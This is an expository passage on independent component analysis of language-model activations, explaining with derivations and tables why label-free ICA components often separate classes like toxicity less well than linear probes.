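# Independent component analysis and class-discriminative features in neural activations

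## What independent component analysis does with neural activations

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for separating mixed signals. In the textbook example, two people speak in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and ICA recovers the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights. Jeanny Hérault and Christian Jutten introduced the method in the mid-1980s, and neuroscientists have long used it to remove eye blinks and heartbeats from brain recordings. Researchers who study how neural networks work internally now apply it to activations, the numbers a network computes, hoping that the recovered signals will be concepts a person can recognise.

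An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input or one token (a word or piece of a word). In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, each activation has 768 entries. An activation's score along a direction in that space is its dot product with the direction vector. If toxic and harmless texts have systematically different scores along some direction, that direction is a class-discriminative feature for toxicity.

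The standard way to find such a direction is to train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier fitted to labelled activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the idea to Alain and Bengio in 2016. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), for example, had a language model respond to toxic prompts, averaged one layer's activations over each response, took labels from a separate toxicity classifier and fitted a logistic regression. The regression's weight vector gives the direction. The probe is kept linear because a more flexible classifier can separate two classes with a nonlinear boundary that corresponds to no direction, as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) points out. The usual score for a probe is its AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores above a random member of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect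 separation.

Probes tend to do very well. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which covers concepts such as deception and authorization, one linear method trained on labels averaged an AUROC of 0.997 on held-out examples, and logistic regression reached exactly 1.0 in 67% of the cases tested. Those probes had 400 training examples in a space of 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions, where a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of its training data. Training accuracy therefore means little, and even high held-out scores only loosely constrain a probe's exact direction.

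When ICA is fitted to activations without labels, even the component that best separates two classes often separates them weakly. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) followed the word "bank" through GPT-2 Small in a paragraph that uses it twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. They found no single component for "financial versus river". Each occurrence had its own mixture of components, which they labelled with terms such as finance, water, body movement and "follows *a*". This example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is, because it covers only four tokens in one paragraph, and at the last of them the model had not yet processed the words that reveal the river sense. The result is less strange given what ICA optimises, which doesn't involve classes.

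### The model

ICA starts from an assumption about how the data arose:

$$x = As = a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2 + \dots + a_n s_n$$

Here $x$ is an activation with the average activation subtracted, $s$ is a vector of hidden signals (the sources), and $A$ is an unknown mixing matrix, the same for every input. Each source has its own direction $a_i$, a column of $A$, and the source's value on a given input sets how much of that direction goes into the activation. Only $x$ is observable. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) gives three conditions under which the data determine both $A$ and $s$, up to trivial ambiguities: the sources are statistically independent, they have non-Gaussian distributions, and $A$ is square and invertible. The second condition can be relaxed to allow at most one Gaussian source.

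Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Two variables are independent only if learning the value of one never changes the probabilities for the other. For example, suppose a pair of variables is equally likely to be (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) or (0, 1). Their correlation is zero, but they aren't independent, because when the first is −1, the second must be 0.

The ICA model is close to literally true for microphones in a room, but for a language model it is a hypothesis, and ICA is guaranteed to recover the sources only as far as that hypothesis holds. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, make this dependence explicit by treating every method that extracts concepts from activations as a guess at an unknown generating process. They derive the known recovery result for ICA as one case among several. Hyvärinen and Oja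 (2000) observe in the standard tutorial, *Independent Component Analysis*, that when the guess is wrong, the algorithm still returns the directions along which the data look least Gaussian, whether or not these are the sources. It is therefore safer to describe an ICA component in a neural network as one of these directions than as a source.

### Centre, whiten, rotate

The computation begins by centring, which means subtracting the mean activation. Whitening comes next. This is a linear change of coordinates after which every direction has variance one and all coordinates are uncorrelated. If the covariance matrix of the activations has eigenvectors $E$ and eigenvalues on the diagonal of $D$, then

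$$\tilde{x} = E D^{-1/2} E^{\top} x$$

does the job: it measures the data along the axes of the covariance ellipsoid, divides each axis by its standard deviation, and so turns the ellipsoid into a ball. Hyvärinen and Oja say that whitening solves half of the problem, and the count bears them out. A general mixing matrix for GPT-2 Small has 768², or 589,824, free numbers. After whitening the mixing matrix must be orthogonal (a rotation, possibly with reflections), which leaves 294,528.

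Whitened data stay white under any further rotation, so correlations can't determine which rotation to choose. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) describes both ICA and principal component analysis (PCA), the older method that ranks directions by variance, as searches for a unit vector $w$ that makes the average of some function $G(w \cdot x)$ extreme. PCA uses $G(s) = s^2$, whose average on whitened data is 1 in every direction, so it can't distinguish between directions. ICA needs a different $G$, a contrast function that measures how far the scores along $w$ are from a Gaussian distribution.

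Gaussian sources also cause trouble at this step. Rotating whitened Gaussian data doesn't change their distribution, so no contrast function can distinguish one rotation from another. ICA software still returns an answer. If the data contain several Gaussian components, the "sources" it reports among them reflect random fluctuations in the sample, according to *How Many Separable Sources?*, and a distribution only slightly different from Gaussian may behave just as badly at realistic sample sizes.

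The classical contrast is excess kurtosis, which for a score $y$ of mean zero and variance one is

$$\mathrm{kurt}(y) = \mathbb{E}[y^4] - 3.$$

Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian, positive for a spiky distribution with heavy tails, and negative for a flat distribution or one with two balanced humps. ICA with this contrast looks for large values of either sign. The fourth power makes it sensitive to outliers. A single activation ten standard deviations out adds 10,000 times as much to the average as an activation one standard deviation out. *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen) showed that almost any error function can be made into a contrast, including functions less sensitive to outliers. The most common of these, and the one Liu and Han use, is $G(u) = \log\cosh(u)$, which grows only in proportion to $|u|$ for large scores. With this contrast,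 the same outlier adds only about 21 times as much as the activation one standard deviation out. The difference matters because language models produce enormous activations on some tokens.

FastICA, the most popular algorithm for the rotation, begins with a random unit vector $w$ and repeats two operations on the whitened data, where $g$ is the derivative of $G$ (the hyperbolic tangent in the case of log cosh):

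$$w^{+} = \mathbb{E}[\,x\, g(w^{\top}x)\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,g'(w^{\top}x)\,]\, w, \qquad w = w^{+} / \lVert w^{+} \rVert$$

The first term averages the activations, each weighted by a function of its current score. The second is a correction from Newton's method, which makes the algorithm fast. The algorithm stops when the old and new $w$ lie along the same line. To find many components, it updates many such vectors and makes them orthogonal after every step, either one after another or all together. Otherwise, several would converge to the same component. FastICA needs good estimates of the averages, which take a great many samples in high dimensions.

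### Why non-Gaussian stands in for independent

Independent component analysis can find independent directions by searching for non-Gaussian ones because, by the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend toward a Gaussian. The score along an arbitrary direction is a weighted sum of the independent sources. It is usually more Gaussian than the sources themselves, and least Gaussian when all the weight is on one source.

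With kurtosis this takes two lines of algebra. For independent variables $\mathrm{kurt}(x_1 + x_2) = \mathrm{kurt}(x_1) + \mathrm{kurt}(x_2)$, and multiplying a variable by $\alpha$ multiplies its kurtosis by $\alpha^4$ (in the form of the definition that doesn't presuppose unit variance). A unit-variance mixture $y = z_1 s_1 + z_2 s_2$ of two unit-variance sources has $z_1^2 + z_2^2 = 1$, and therefore

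$$\mathrm{kurt}(y) = z_1^4\, \mathrm{kurt}(s_1) + z_2^4\, \mathrm{kurt}(s_2).$$

Blending independent sources reduces kurtosis because the fourth power of a mixing weight below one is small. An equal blend of two independent sources with the same distribution has half the excess kurtosis of either source, and an equal blend of a hundred has a hundredth.

Hyvärinen and Oja's own example makes a good test. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives each a variance of one and an excess kurtosis of −1.2, and let the observed variables be $x_1 = 2s_1 + 3s_2$ and $x_2 = 2s_1 + s_2$. The covariance matrix has 13 and 5 on its diagonal and 7 off it. Its eigenvalues are about 17.06 and 0.94, so the leading principal component accounts for 95% of the variance. After scaling every score to unit variance, the candidates compare as follows:

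| Score | Weight on $s_1$ | Weight on $s_2$ | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.55 | 0.83 | −0.69 |
| $x_2$ | 0.89 | 0.45 | −0.82 |
| Leading principal component | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.61 |
| Other principal component | 0.75 | −0.66 | −0.61 |
| ICA components | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | −1.2 |

PCA separated the two sources less well than the raw variables did. Both of its components are nearly even blends of the sources, because variance is greatest in the direction where the sources add together. ICA rotates away from that direction. With the kurtosis contrast and unlimited data, one FastICA step replaces each source's weight by its cube (times the source's kurtosis) and then rescales. Starting from the leading principal component, the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger falls from 0.88 to 0.69, 0.33, 0.03 and then 0.00004. After these four steps, the score is almost exactly $s_2$.

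The central-limit argument is a heuristic, and Hyvärinen and Oja back it with an exact identity. Mutual information measures the total dependence among a set of variables and is zero only if they are independent. Negentropy, $J(y)$, measures how far the entropy of $y$ falls short of that of a Gaussian with the same variance. For uncorrelated scores of unit variance,

$$I(y_1, \dots, y_n) = C - \sum_i J(y_i),$$

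where $C$ does not depend on the rotation. Making the scores jointly as non-Gaussian as possible is the same as making them as independent as possible. Negentropy itself is hard to estimate from data, and log cosh and kurtosis serve as cheap substitutes for it.

### What ICA leaves open, and how many components it can return

The data don't determine a component's scale or sign, because doubling $s_i$ and halving $a_i$ leaves $x$ unchanged, and so does flipping the sign of both. By convention, every component is scaled to have variance one, but its sign stays arbitrary, which is why Liu and Han label the positive and negative sides of a component separately. The order is also arbitrary, so component 12 in one fit may be component 400 in the next, possibly with its sign flipped. Anyone comparing two fits has to match the components first.

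Because $A$ is square, ICA returns at most as many components as the activation has dimensions, which is 768 for GPT-2 Small. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the more widely used label-free method, don't have this limit. An SAE is a network trained to represent each activation using a few directions from a large dictionary, which may contain many times more directions than the space has dimensions. However, Squires and Ravikumar note that training the same SAE on the same data with different random seeds can produce very different dictionaries.

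### Reading a component and writing it back

Each component has two vectors, a reading direction and a writing direction. The dot product of the reading direction with an activation gives the component's score. Raising the score by one adds the writing direction to the activation. In the ICA model, writing directions are the columns of $A$ and reading directions are the rows of its inverse. Liu and Han compute the reading map as $R = WK$, where $K$ is the whitening matrix and $W$ the rotation, and the writing map as the pseudo-inverse of $R$.

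In the two-source example, the writing direction of $s_1$ is (2, 2) and its reading direction is (−0.25, 0.75), 63 degrees away. Scoring activations with the writing direction by mistake gives $2x_1 + 2x_2 = 8s_1 + 8s_2$, an equal blend of both sources. A reading direction must be perpendicular to the writing directions of all the other sources, so it depends on them as well as on its own source. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) study image networks, using the reading direction to detect where a concept is present and the writing direction to test how the output changes when they add more of it.

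They also give a formula, from earlier work, that leads from one to the other. If $z$ is the score along a reading direction, the writing direction is

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, z]}{\mathrm{var}[z]}.$$

For $z = s_1$ in the example, this returns (2, 2), as expected. When $z$ is a class label of 0 or 1, the formula returns the difference between the two class means. A difference of means is therefore a writing direction, whereas a probe's weight vector is a reading direction. We compare an ICA component with a probe by their reading directions or their scores, because the component's writing direction can point well away from the probe's weights even when the two scores agree on every input.

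## Why the most independent directions need not separate the classes

A linear probe and an ICA component each read activations along a direction, and on whitened activations both methods select that direction from the same set of unit vectors. The two directions can still differ greatly because the methods maximise different quantities, and only the probe's quantity involves the classes.

### Two objectives over the same directions

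The classical labelled method is Fisher's linear discriminant. Suppose two classes make up shares $p$ and $q = 1 - p$ of the data. Their means are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and both scatter around their means with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Along a direction $w$, the class means lie $w^{\top}(\mu_2 - \mu_1)$ apart and each class has variance $w^{\top}\Sigma w$. The linear discriminant is the direction in which the squared gap is largest relative to that variance:

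$$\theta = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_2 - \mu_1), \qquad D^2 = (\mu_2 - \mu_1)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_2 - \mu_1)$$

The separation $D$ is the gap between the class means along $\theta$, in within-class standard deviations. If both classes are Gaussian, the AUROC is $\Phi(D/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 0.76 at $D = 1$, 0.92 at $D = 2$, 0.98 at $D = 3$ and 0.998 at $D = 4$. The average AUROC of 0.997 in *Geometric Evolution Maps* would correspond to a $D$ just under 4. With enough data, a logistic regression probe on such classes converges to the discriminant direction.

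Whitening makes the comparison with ICA direct. Every direction then has a total variance of one, which splits into a part between the classes and a part within them. Under this constraint, maximising the between-class part alone is the same as maximising Fisher's ratio, as the thesis *Extraction of independent discriminant features for improved classification performance* points out. The between-class part is just the squared correlation between the score and the class label. For a single direction, the two objectives are therefore

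$$\text{discriminant:}\quad \max_w\ \mathrm{corr}(w^{\top}\tilde{x},\ \text{label})^2$$

$$\text{ICA:}\quad \max_w\ \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[G(w^{\top}\tilde{x})] - \mathbb{E}[G(\nu)]\,\bigr|$$

where $G$ is the contrast function and $\nu$ is a standard Gaussian variable. If someone relabels the same texts by language instead of toxicity, the discriminant moves and every ICA component stays where it was. A component can line up with a class only if the class happens to change the shape of the distribution, and changes it enough to stand out.

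### The case where the two coincide

The most independent direction and the one that best separates the classes coincide when the data come from two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix. Peña and Prieto showed in 2001 that the direction of extreme kurtosis is then the linear discriminant. They were working on projection pursuit, which searches for the single most interesting direction in a dataset, and FastICA does this kind of search when run one component at a time. Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta (2021) prove the result again in *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* and work out how precisely the discriminant can be estimated without labels.

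If we rescale the space so that each class becomes a round Gaussian cloud, then rotate it so that the two means differ only along the first axis, the first coordinate is a mixture of two bell curves whose means are $D$ apart. The other coordinates are standard Gaussians, identical in both classes and independent of the first. The data therefore fit the ICA equation with a single non-Gaussian source. In a 768-dimensional activation, the other 767 sources would be Gaussian and ICA would return arbitrary components among them, but the direction that separates the classes would be well defined. The rescaling doesn't need labels, because whitening with the overall covariance differs from whitening with the within-class covariance only by a stretch along the discriminant axis.

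The kurtosis of the class direction follows from the blending formula for independent sources. Write the score along the discriminant as $y = c + e$, where $e$ is Gaussian with variance one and $c$ is the offset due to the class: $qD$ with probability $p$, and $-pD$ with probability $q$. The offset has mean zero and variance $pqD^2$. Its excess kurtosis, after scaling to unit variance, is

$$\frac{p^3 + q^3}{pq} - 3 = \frac{1}{pq} - 6,$$

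because $p^3 + q^3 = 1 - 3pq$. The offset accounts for a fraction $b = pqD^2/(1 + pqD^2)$ of the variance of $y$. Blending multiplies its kurtosis by $b^2$, and the Gaussian part adds nothing, so

$$\mathrm{kurt}(y) = b^2\left(\frac{1}{pq} - 6\right) = \frac{pq\,(1 - 6pq)\,D^4}{(1 + pqD^2)^2}.$$

The same expression holds along any other direction, with a smaller separation in place of $D$. Its absolute value rises with the separation, so it is largest along the discriminant. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, derive how quickly the signal weakens as a direction tilts into Gaussian noise. On fully whitened data, their result amounts to multiplying the kurtosis by $\cos^4\varphi$ for a tilt of $\varphi$, so a quarter of it remains at 45 degrees.

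| Share of the smaller class | $D = 1$ | $D = 2$ | $D = 4$ | $D = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.08 | −0.50 | −1.28 | −1.85 |
| 30% | −0.04 | −0.26 | −0.74 | −1.13 |
| 21.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.38 | 2.8 | 10.3 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.8 | 23.5 |

A class separation large enough to be useful to a probe can leave the excess kurtosis almost at zero. Balanced classes with $D = 1$ give an AUROC of 0.76 and an excess kurtosis of −0.08. The sample kurtosis of Gaussian data has a standard error of about $\sqrt{24/n}$, so distinguishing −0.08 from zero at two standard errors takes about 15,000 activations, even if the direction to test is already known. At $D = 2$ the AUROC is 0.92, but a histogram of the scores still has only one peak, because a balanced mixture of two Gaussians with equal variance has two peaks only when $D$ exceeds 2.

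Most projections of high-dimensional data also look approximately normal, according to a 1984 result by Diaconis and Freedman cited in *Kurtosis-Based Projection Pursuit for Matrix-Valued Data* (Radojicic, Nordhausen and Virta, 2021). A direction that weakly separates a class therefore gives a slightly flattened distribution that is hard to tell apart from many others.

### Shares at which the class disappears

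The row of zeros in the table is not a rounding effect. The factor $1 - 6pq$ vanishes when $pq = 1/6$, which happens at

$$p = \frac{1}{2} \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt{12}},$$

or about 21.1% and 78.9%. If toxic texts make up 21.1% of the data, then under this model every direction has an excess kurtosis of zero, including the discriminant, however far apart the classes lie. A balanced mixture is flatter than a Gaussian, which lowers the kurtosis, while a rare class adds a long tail on one side, which raises it. At 21.1% the two effects cancel.

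Skewness, the third-moment measure of asymmetry, doesn't have this problem, but it has another. The same decomposition gives

$$\mathrm{skew}(y) = \frac{pq\,(q - p)\,D^3}{(1 + pqD^2)^{3/2}},$$

which vanishes at $p = 0.5$, because a balanced mixture is symmetric. Radojičić and colleagues therefore suggest maximising a weighted sum of squared skewness and squared excess kurtosis. The two never vanish together, so the combined objective picks out the discriminant at every class share. They recommend a weight of about 0.8 on skewness.

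Switching from kurtosis to log cosh still leaves a blind share. Log cosh and the other contrasts in common use are even functions, meaning that they give $u$ and $-u$ the same value. The difference between an even contrast's average along the discriminant and its average for a Gaussian has one sign for well-separated balanced classes and the opposite sign for a rare, distant class. This difference changes continuously with the class share, so it must be zero at some share in between.

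For weakly separated classes, the crossing is close to 21% for any smooth even contrast. When the score's density is expanded around a Gaussian, the skewness term is odd, so it contributes nothing to the average of an even contrast. The first remaining term is proportional to excess kurtosis. At larger separations the crossing moves a little, to about 22% for log cosh at $D = 4$. With log cosh, the signals along the other directions don't all vanish at exactly the same share, but they are small near the crossing.

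ICA's results therefore depend on the mix of classes in the dataset, which is not a property of the network. The direction $\theta$ does not depend on $p$, so in this model probes trained on a balanced sample and on a sample with 5% toxic text estimate the same direction. But the kurtosis along that direction changes in size and even sign with the mix. A researcher who fits ICA to a half-and-half dataset, a 20% toxic dataset and ordinary web text could find the class direction in the first, lose it in the second and perhaps recover it in the third, even though the network represents toxicity the same way in all three.

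The negative kurtosis of balanced classes does not itself prevent FastICA from finding them. Radojicic and colleagues give the usual heuristic that minimising kurtosis finds clusters of roughly equal size, while maximising it finds outliers, and FastICA can do either. Under the cubing rule described earlier, a negative kurtosis only reverses the vector, and the stopping rule ignores reversals. This is why FastICA recovered the earlier example's two uniform sources, whose kurtosis was −1.2.

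Infomax, a different ICA algorithm, had to be extended before it could separate flat and heavy-tailed sources from the same mixture. Lee and Sejnowski (1997) did this in *Independent Component Analysis for Mixed Sub-Gaussian and Super-Gaussian Sources*. The sign of the kurtosis can still matter after the fit. A component that separates two balanced classes has negative kurtosis, so keeping only the components with the highest kurtosis will discard it.

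### What the missing labels cost

A direction can be the right one in unlimited data and still be hard to estimate from a sample. The labelled and the label-free estimates both scatter around $\theta$, with errors that shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Radojičić and colleagues show that in large samples the two error covariance matrices are proportional, so a single number compares the methods. For the kurtosis search it is

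$$C_\kappa = \frac{6 + 24pqD^2 + 9pq(1 - 2pq)D^4 + pq(1 - 3pq)D^6}{pq\,(1 - 6pq)^2\,D^6}.$$

The kurtosis search needs $C_\kappa$ times as many samples as the labelled method to reach the same accuracy. For balanced classes the expression reduces to

$$C_\kappa = 1 + \frac{18}{D^2} + \frac{96}{D^4} + \frac{96}{D^6},$$

which is 211 at $D = 1$, 13 at $D = 2$ and 4.3 at $D = 3$. A direction that 1,000 labelled activations determine to some accuracy takes 211,000 unlabelled ones at $D = 1$. As $D$ grows, the constant approaches one: when two balanced clouds are very far apart, labels add almost nothing, because anyone can see which point belongs where. The next table gives the same constant for other shares, alongside the corresponding constant for the skewness search.

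| Share of the smaller class | Search | $D = 1$ | $D = 2$ | $D = 3$ | $D = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | kurtosis | 211 | 13 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 50% | skewness | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| 20% | kurtosis | 42,600 | 2,585 | 967 | 628 |
| 20% | skewness | 54 | 9.1 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 5% | kurtosis | 312 | 12 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 5% | skewness | 61 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

The 20% rows show that the kurtosis search also does badly when the class share is merely close to the blind share. Even at $D = 4$, where a probe is nearly perfect, the kurtosis search needs a sample 628 times as large as the labelled one, while the skewness search needs one four times as large. ICA with an even contrast makes little use of the information in the skewness.

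Simulations by Radojičić and colleagues agree with the formulas when the classes are reasonably far apart. In ten dimensions, the combined objective estimated the discriminant very well with about 2,000 samples or more in most of the settings they tried, while the kurtosis search did badly near the class shares to which it is blind. When the classes were weakly separated ($D = 1$), the average errors had still not settled at 32,000 samples, even in only three dimensions.

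Their one real dataset has 889 companies, 457 healthy and 432 bankrupt, each described by four numbers. The combined search clearly beat PCA, but the inner product between its direction and the direction found using labels was only about 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. They attribute this to the small sample and the closeness of the two groups. With only four dimensions and nearly balanced classes, though, the data was easy compared with language-model activations.

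The constants depend on several assumptions, most of which favour ICA. The classes are assumed to be exactly Gaussian with equal covariance, and the samples to be independent draws, although neighbouring tokens of one text are not independent. The search is assumed to find the global optimum of its objective, although the same paper notes that projection pursuit is notorious for getting stuck in local optima. The dimension is also assumed to stay fixed while the sample grows without limit. With hundreds of dimensions and a finite sample, the search has many more opportunities to find directions that look non-Gaussian by chance. The figure of 211 is therefore better read as an estimate for good conditions than as a forecast for GPT-2 Small.

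### Competition from everything else that is non-Gaussian

So far, the class has been the only non-Gaussian feature in the data, but a language model's activations contain others. Suppose one direction responds to Cyrillic text, which makes up 1% of the tokens and lies ten standard deviations from the rest. By the same formula, that direction has an excess kurtosis of 23.5. If toxicity is a balanced class with $D = 2$, its direction has an excess kurtosis of −0.5. The Cyrillic direction is then the most non-Gaussian, but its AUROC for toxicity is 0.5 unless script and toxicity are related.

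If the two signals are independent, ICA can give each its own component, since each is a source. Under the cubing rule, a given run converges to the source with the largest product of starting weight and square root of absolute kurtosis. For a run to converge to the toxicity direction instead of the Cyrillic direction, the toxicity direction needs a starting weight 6.9 times as large.

Less extreme sources can also keep the algorithm from finding the class direction first. One example is a source with a Laplace distribution, a common heavy-tailed shape with an excess kurtosis of 3. From a random start in the plane of this source's direction and the class direction, the algorithm converges to the class direction about one time in four. Once it has found a strong source, later vectors must be orthogonal to that source, so a full run would eventually find the class direction if the model were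 correct and there were plenty of data. But a researcher who extracts only 50 of 768 components may stop well before then.

Heavy tails can also sit on the class direction itself, where orthogonality is no help. Let the scores within each class have excess kurtosis $k$ instead of zero. The numerator of the formula gains a $k$:

$$\mathrm{kurt}(y) = \frac{pq\,(1 - 6pq)\,D^4 + k}{(1 + pqD^2)^2}$$

For balanced classes at $D = 2$, this equals $(k - 2)/4$. Noise with $k = 2$ has lighter tails than a Laplace distribution, but it raises the kurtosis along the discriminant by as much as the class separation lowers it, so the kurtosis is zero. The gap between the class means is the same as before, and so is the linear discriminant, because it depends only on means and covariances. A contrast other than kurtosis might still pick up the direction, since the distribution isn't Gaussian. But when the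 noise can be heavy-tailed, no class share guarantees a nonzero kurtosis, and it can be zero even at 50%.

Classes that differ in spread cause a stranger problem. Grozavescu and Girolami give the excess kurtosis for two Gaussian classes whose variances along a direction are $v_1$ and $v_2$ and whose means lie $\Delta$ apart. Write $r = v_1 - v_2$ for the difference in variance and $V = pv_1 + qv_2 + pq\Delta^2$ for the total variance. Then

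$$\kappa = \frac{pq}{V^2}\left[(1 - 6pq)\,\Delta^4 + 6(q - p)\,r\,\Delta^2 + 3r^2\right].$$

Another example with balanced classes has two independent directions. Along the first, the class means lie two standard deviations apart and the variances are equal, so the kurtosis is −0.5 and the AUROC is 0.92. Along the second, the means coincide, but one class has variance 1.5 and the other 0.5. The kurtosis there is +0.75, so the second direction is more non-Gaussian by this measure, yet its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Its non-Gaussianity comes from the difference in variance between the classes. A component like this does carry class information, since extreme scores of either sign mostly come from the more variable class, but a linear probe or an AUROC on the raw score won't detect it.

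In these examples, each class corresponds to a single direction. If the network defines a class through many features at once, each with its own component, ICA is even less likely to return the discriminant.

### Adding labels to ICA

Researchers in pattern recognition found the same mismatch two decades ago, mostly with images of faces. Kwak (2008), in *Feature extraction for classification problems and its application to face recognition*, states that ICA does worse than Fisher's discriminant for classification because it does not use class information. The remedy was to add class information to ICA.

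Kwak and Choi (2003), in *Feature extraction based on ICA for binary classification problems*, append the binary class label to the data and treat it as one of the hidden sources. A standard ICA algorithm then produces some features that carry information about the label and others that don't, which the user discards. Kwak later extended the method to many classes by adding one label variable per class.

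Dhir and Lee (2009), in *Discriminant Independent Component Analysis*, take a more direct approach. They maximise each feature's negentropy and between-class variance, the two quantities compared above, in a single objective. They report much better classification than with ordinary ICA features, and higher values of Fisher's criterion. The higher Fisher values are almost guaranteed, because on whitened data the added term is Fisher's criterion in another form. Moattari (2026), in *Beyond Correlation*, continues this line of work by proposing new dependence criteria that use labels and testing them on handwritten digits and faces.

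These methods are reasonable for building an accurate classifier with fairly independent features. They are much less useful for checking whether an existing probe's direction reflects real structure in the activations. Suppose the toxic texts in a dataset happen to be shorter than the harmless ones. A probe may pick up length instead of toxicity, and discriminant ICA, trained on the same labels, may do the same. Agreement between the two then mostly shows that they were trained on the same labels. With few examples and many dimensions, either method could even fit random labels.

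Ordinary ICA does not have this weakness because it computes its components without the labels. A researcher uses the labels only afterwards, to look for components that differ between classes. This selection can still produce false positives, but the researcher is choosing among at most 768 fixed directions in GPT-2 Small, whereas a probe can use any direction in the space.

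## How a class signal spreads over many components

In the two-class model of the previous section, the class was one of the sources, so ICA could find it. Many labels don't correspond to a single source. Whether a text counts as toxic may depend on insults, threats, slurs and several other things, and the network may represent each of these separately. If ICA recovers those features correctly, it spreads the class signal over several components, and no single component separates toxic from harmless text well.

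### When a sum defines the class

Take 100 independent features, each with mean zero, variance one and the same excess kurtosis $k$. Call an input positive if the features add up to more than zero. The scaled sum

$$y = \tfrac{1}{10}\,(s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{100})$$

has variance one and separates the two classes perfectly, because its sign is the label. By the blending formula, its excess kurtosis is a hundredth of each feature's:

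$$\mathrm{kurt}(y) = 100 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^4 k = \frac{k}{100}.$$

If the features have Laplace distributions, each has an excess kurtosis of 3 and their sum has an excess kurtosis of 0.03. Distinguishing 0.03 from zero at two standard errors takes about 107,000 activations, even for someone who already knows the direction. The direction that separates the classes perfectly ranks last in non-Gaussianity, tied only with the sums that flip some of the signs, because among weight vectors of length one, the sum of fourth powers is smallest when all the weights are equal in size.

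ICA instead returns the 100 features, which is correct because they are the sources. Each feature has a correlation of 0.1 with the sum. Its two class means are 0.16 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.54 or 0.55, depending on the shape of its distribution. Someone who inspects the components one at a time will therefore find that each detects the class barely better than chance, even though a single linear direction separates the class without error.

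This is an extreme case because the weights are equal. If one feature accounted for 90% of the sum's variance, the sum's kurtosis would be at least 81% of that feature's, and the component for that feature would separate the classes well.

### A fixed amount of class signal

In whitened coordinates, let $\delta$ be the vector from one class mean to the other. Its entry $\delta_i$ is the gap between the class means on component $i$, in units of that component's overall standard deviation. A rotation changes the entries of $\delta$ but not its length, and this fixed length limits how weak the components can all be at once.

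The length depends on the overall covariance, because that is what whitening uses. With $\Delta = \mu_2 - \mu_1$, the overall covariance is $\Sigma + pq\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$, the sum of the within-class covariance and the part due to the class means. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which inverts a matrix of this form, then gives

$$\sum_i \delta_i^2 = \Delta^{\top}\left(\Sigma + pq\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}\right)^{-1}\Delta = \frac{D^2}{1 + pqD^2}.$$

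Whitened principal components, ICA components and randomly rotated axes all have the same total if they span the whole space, so ICA can only redistribute it across components. This holds even if the classes aren't Gaussian. If the two classes have different covariances, $\Sigma$ is their weighted average.

For balanced classes with $D = 3$ the total is $9/3.25$, or about 2.77. To turn a component's share into an AUROC, we need its separation in within-class standard deviations, $d_i$. The component's overall variance is one, of which $pq\,\delta_i^2$ lies between the classes, so

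$$d_i^2 = \frac{\delta_i^2}{1 - pq\,\delta_i^2}.$$

The table gives the AUROC of each component when several share the signal equally, assuming Gaussian scores within each class.

| Components sharing the signal | AUROC of each at $D = 3$ | AUROC of each as $D$ grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
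| 768 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The last column exists because the total can't exceed $1/pq$, which is 4 for balanced classes. If a hundred components share the signal equally, each is at most 0.56, however far apart the network places the two classes. So a weak best component is poor evidence that the network represents the class weakly.

The conservation rule doesn't determine how evenly ICA divides the total. When everything except the class is Gaussian, all of it goes to one component, as in the two-class model. Vidal, Leman and Aguilera (2024), in *Functional independent component analysis by choice of norm*, study the same effect in data made up of whole curves, such as brain recordings. For two balanced Gaussian classes, they show that the kurtosis of the scores falls to 1 (an excess of −2, the lowest possible value) exactly when near-perfect classification becomes attainable. The class has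 no non-Gaussian competitors in their model, whereas it has a hundred in the sum example.

### Why a probe on all the components still works

Suppose ten components share the class signal equally, with balanced classes and $D = 3$. Each component has a separation of 0.545 and an AUROC of 0.65. If their noise were independent within each class, adding the ten scores would raise the separation by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, to 1.72, giving an AUROC of 0.89. But the sum reaches the full separation of 3 and an AUROC of 0.98.

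The difference comes from correlations within the classes. Whitened components have zero correlation over the whole dataset, and their overall covariance has a between-class part and a within-class part. For components $i$ and $j$,

$$0 = pq\,\delta_i\delta_j + \mathrm{cov}_{\text{within}}(i, j), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{cov}_{\text{within}}(i, j) = -pq\,\delta_i\delta_j.$$

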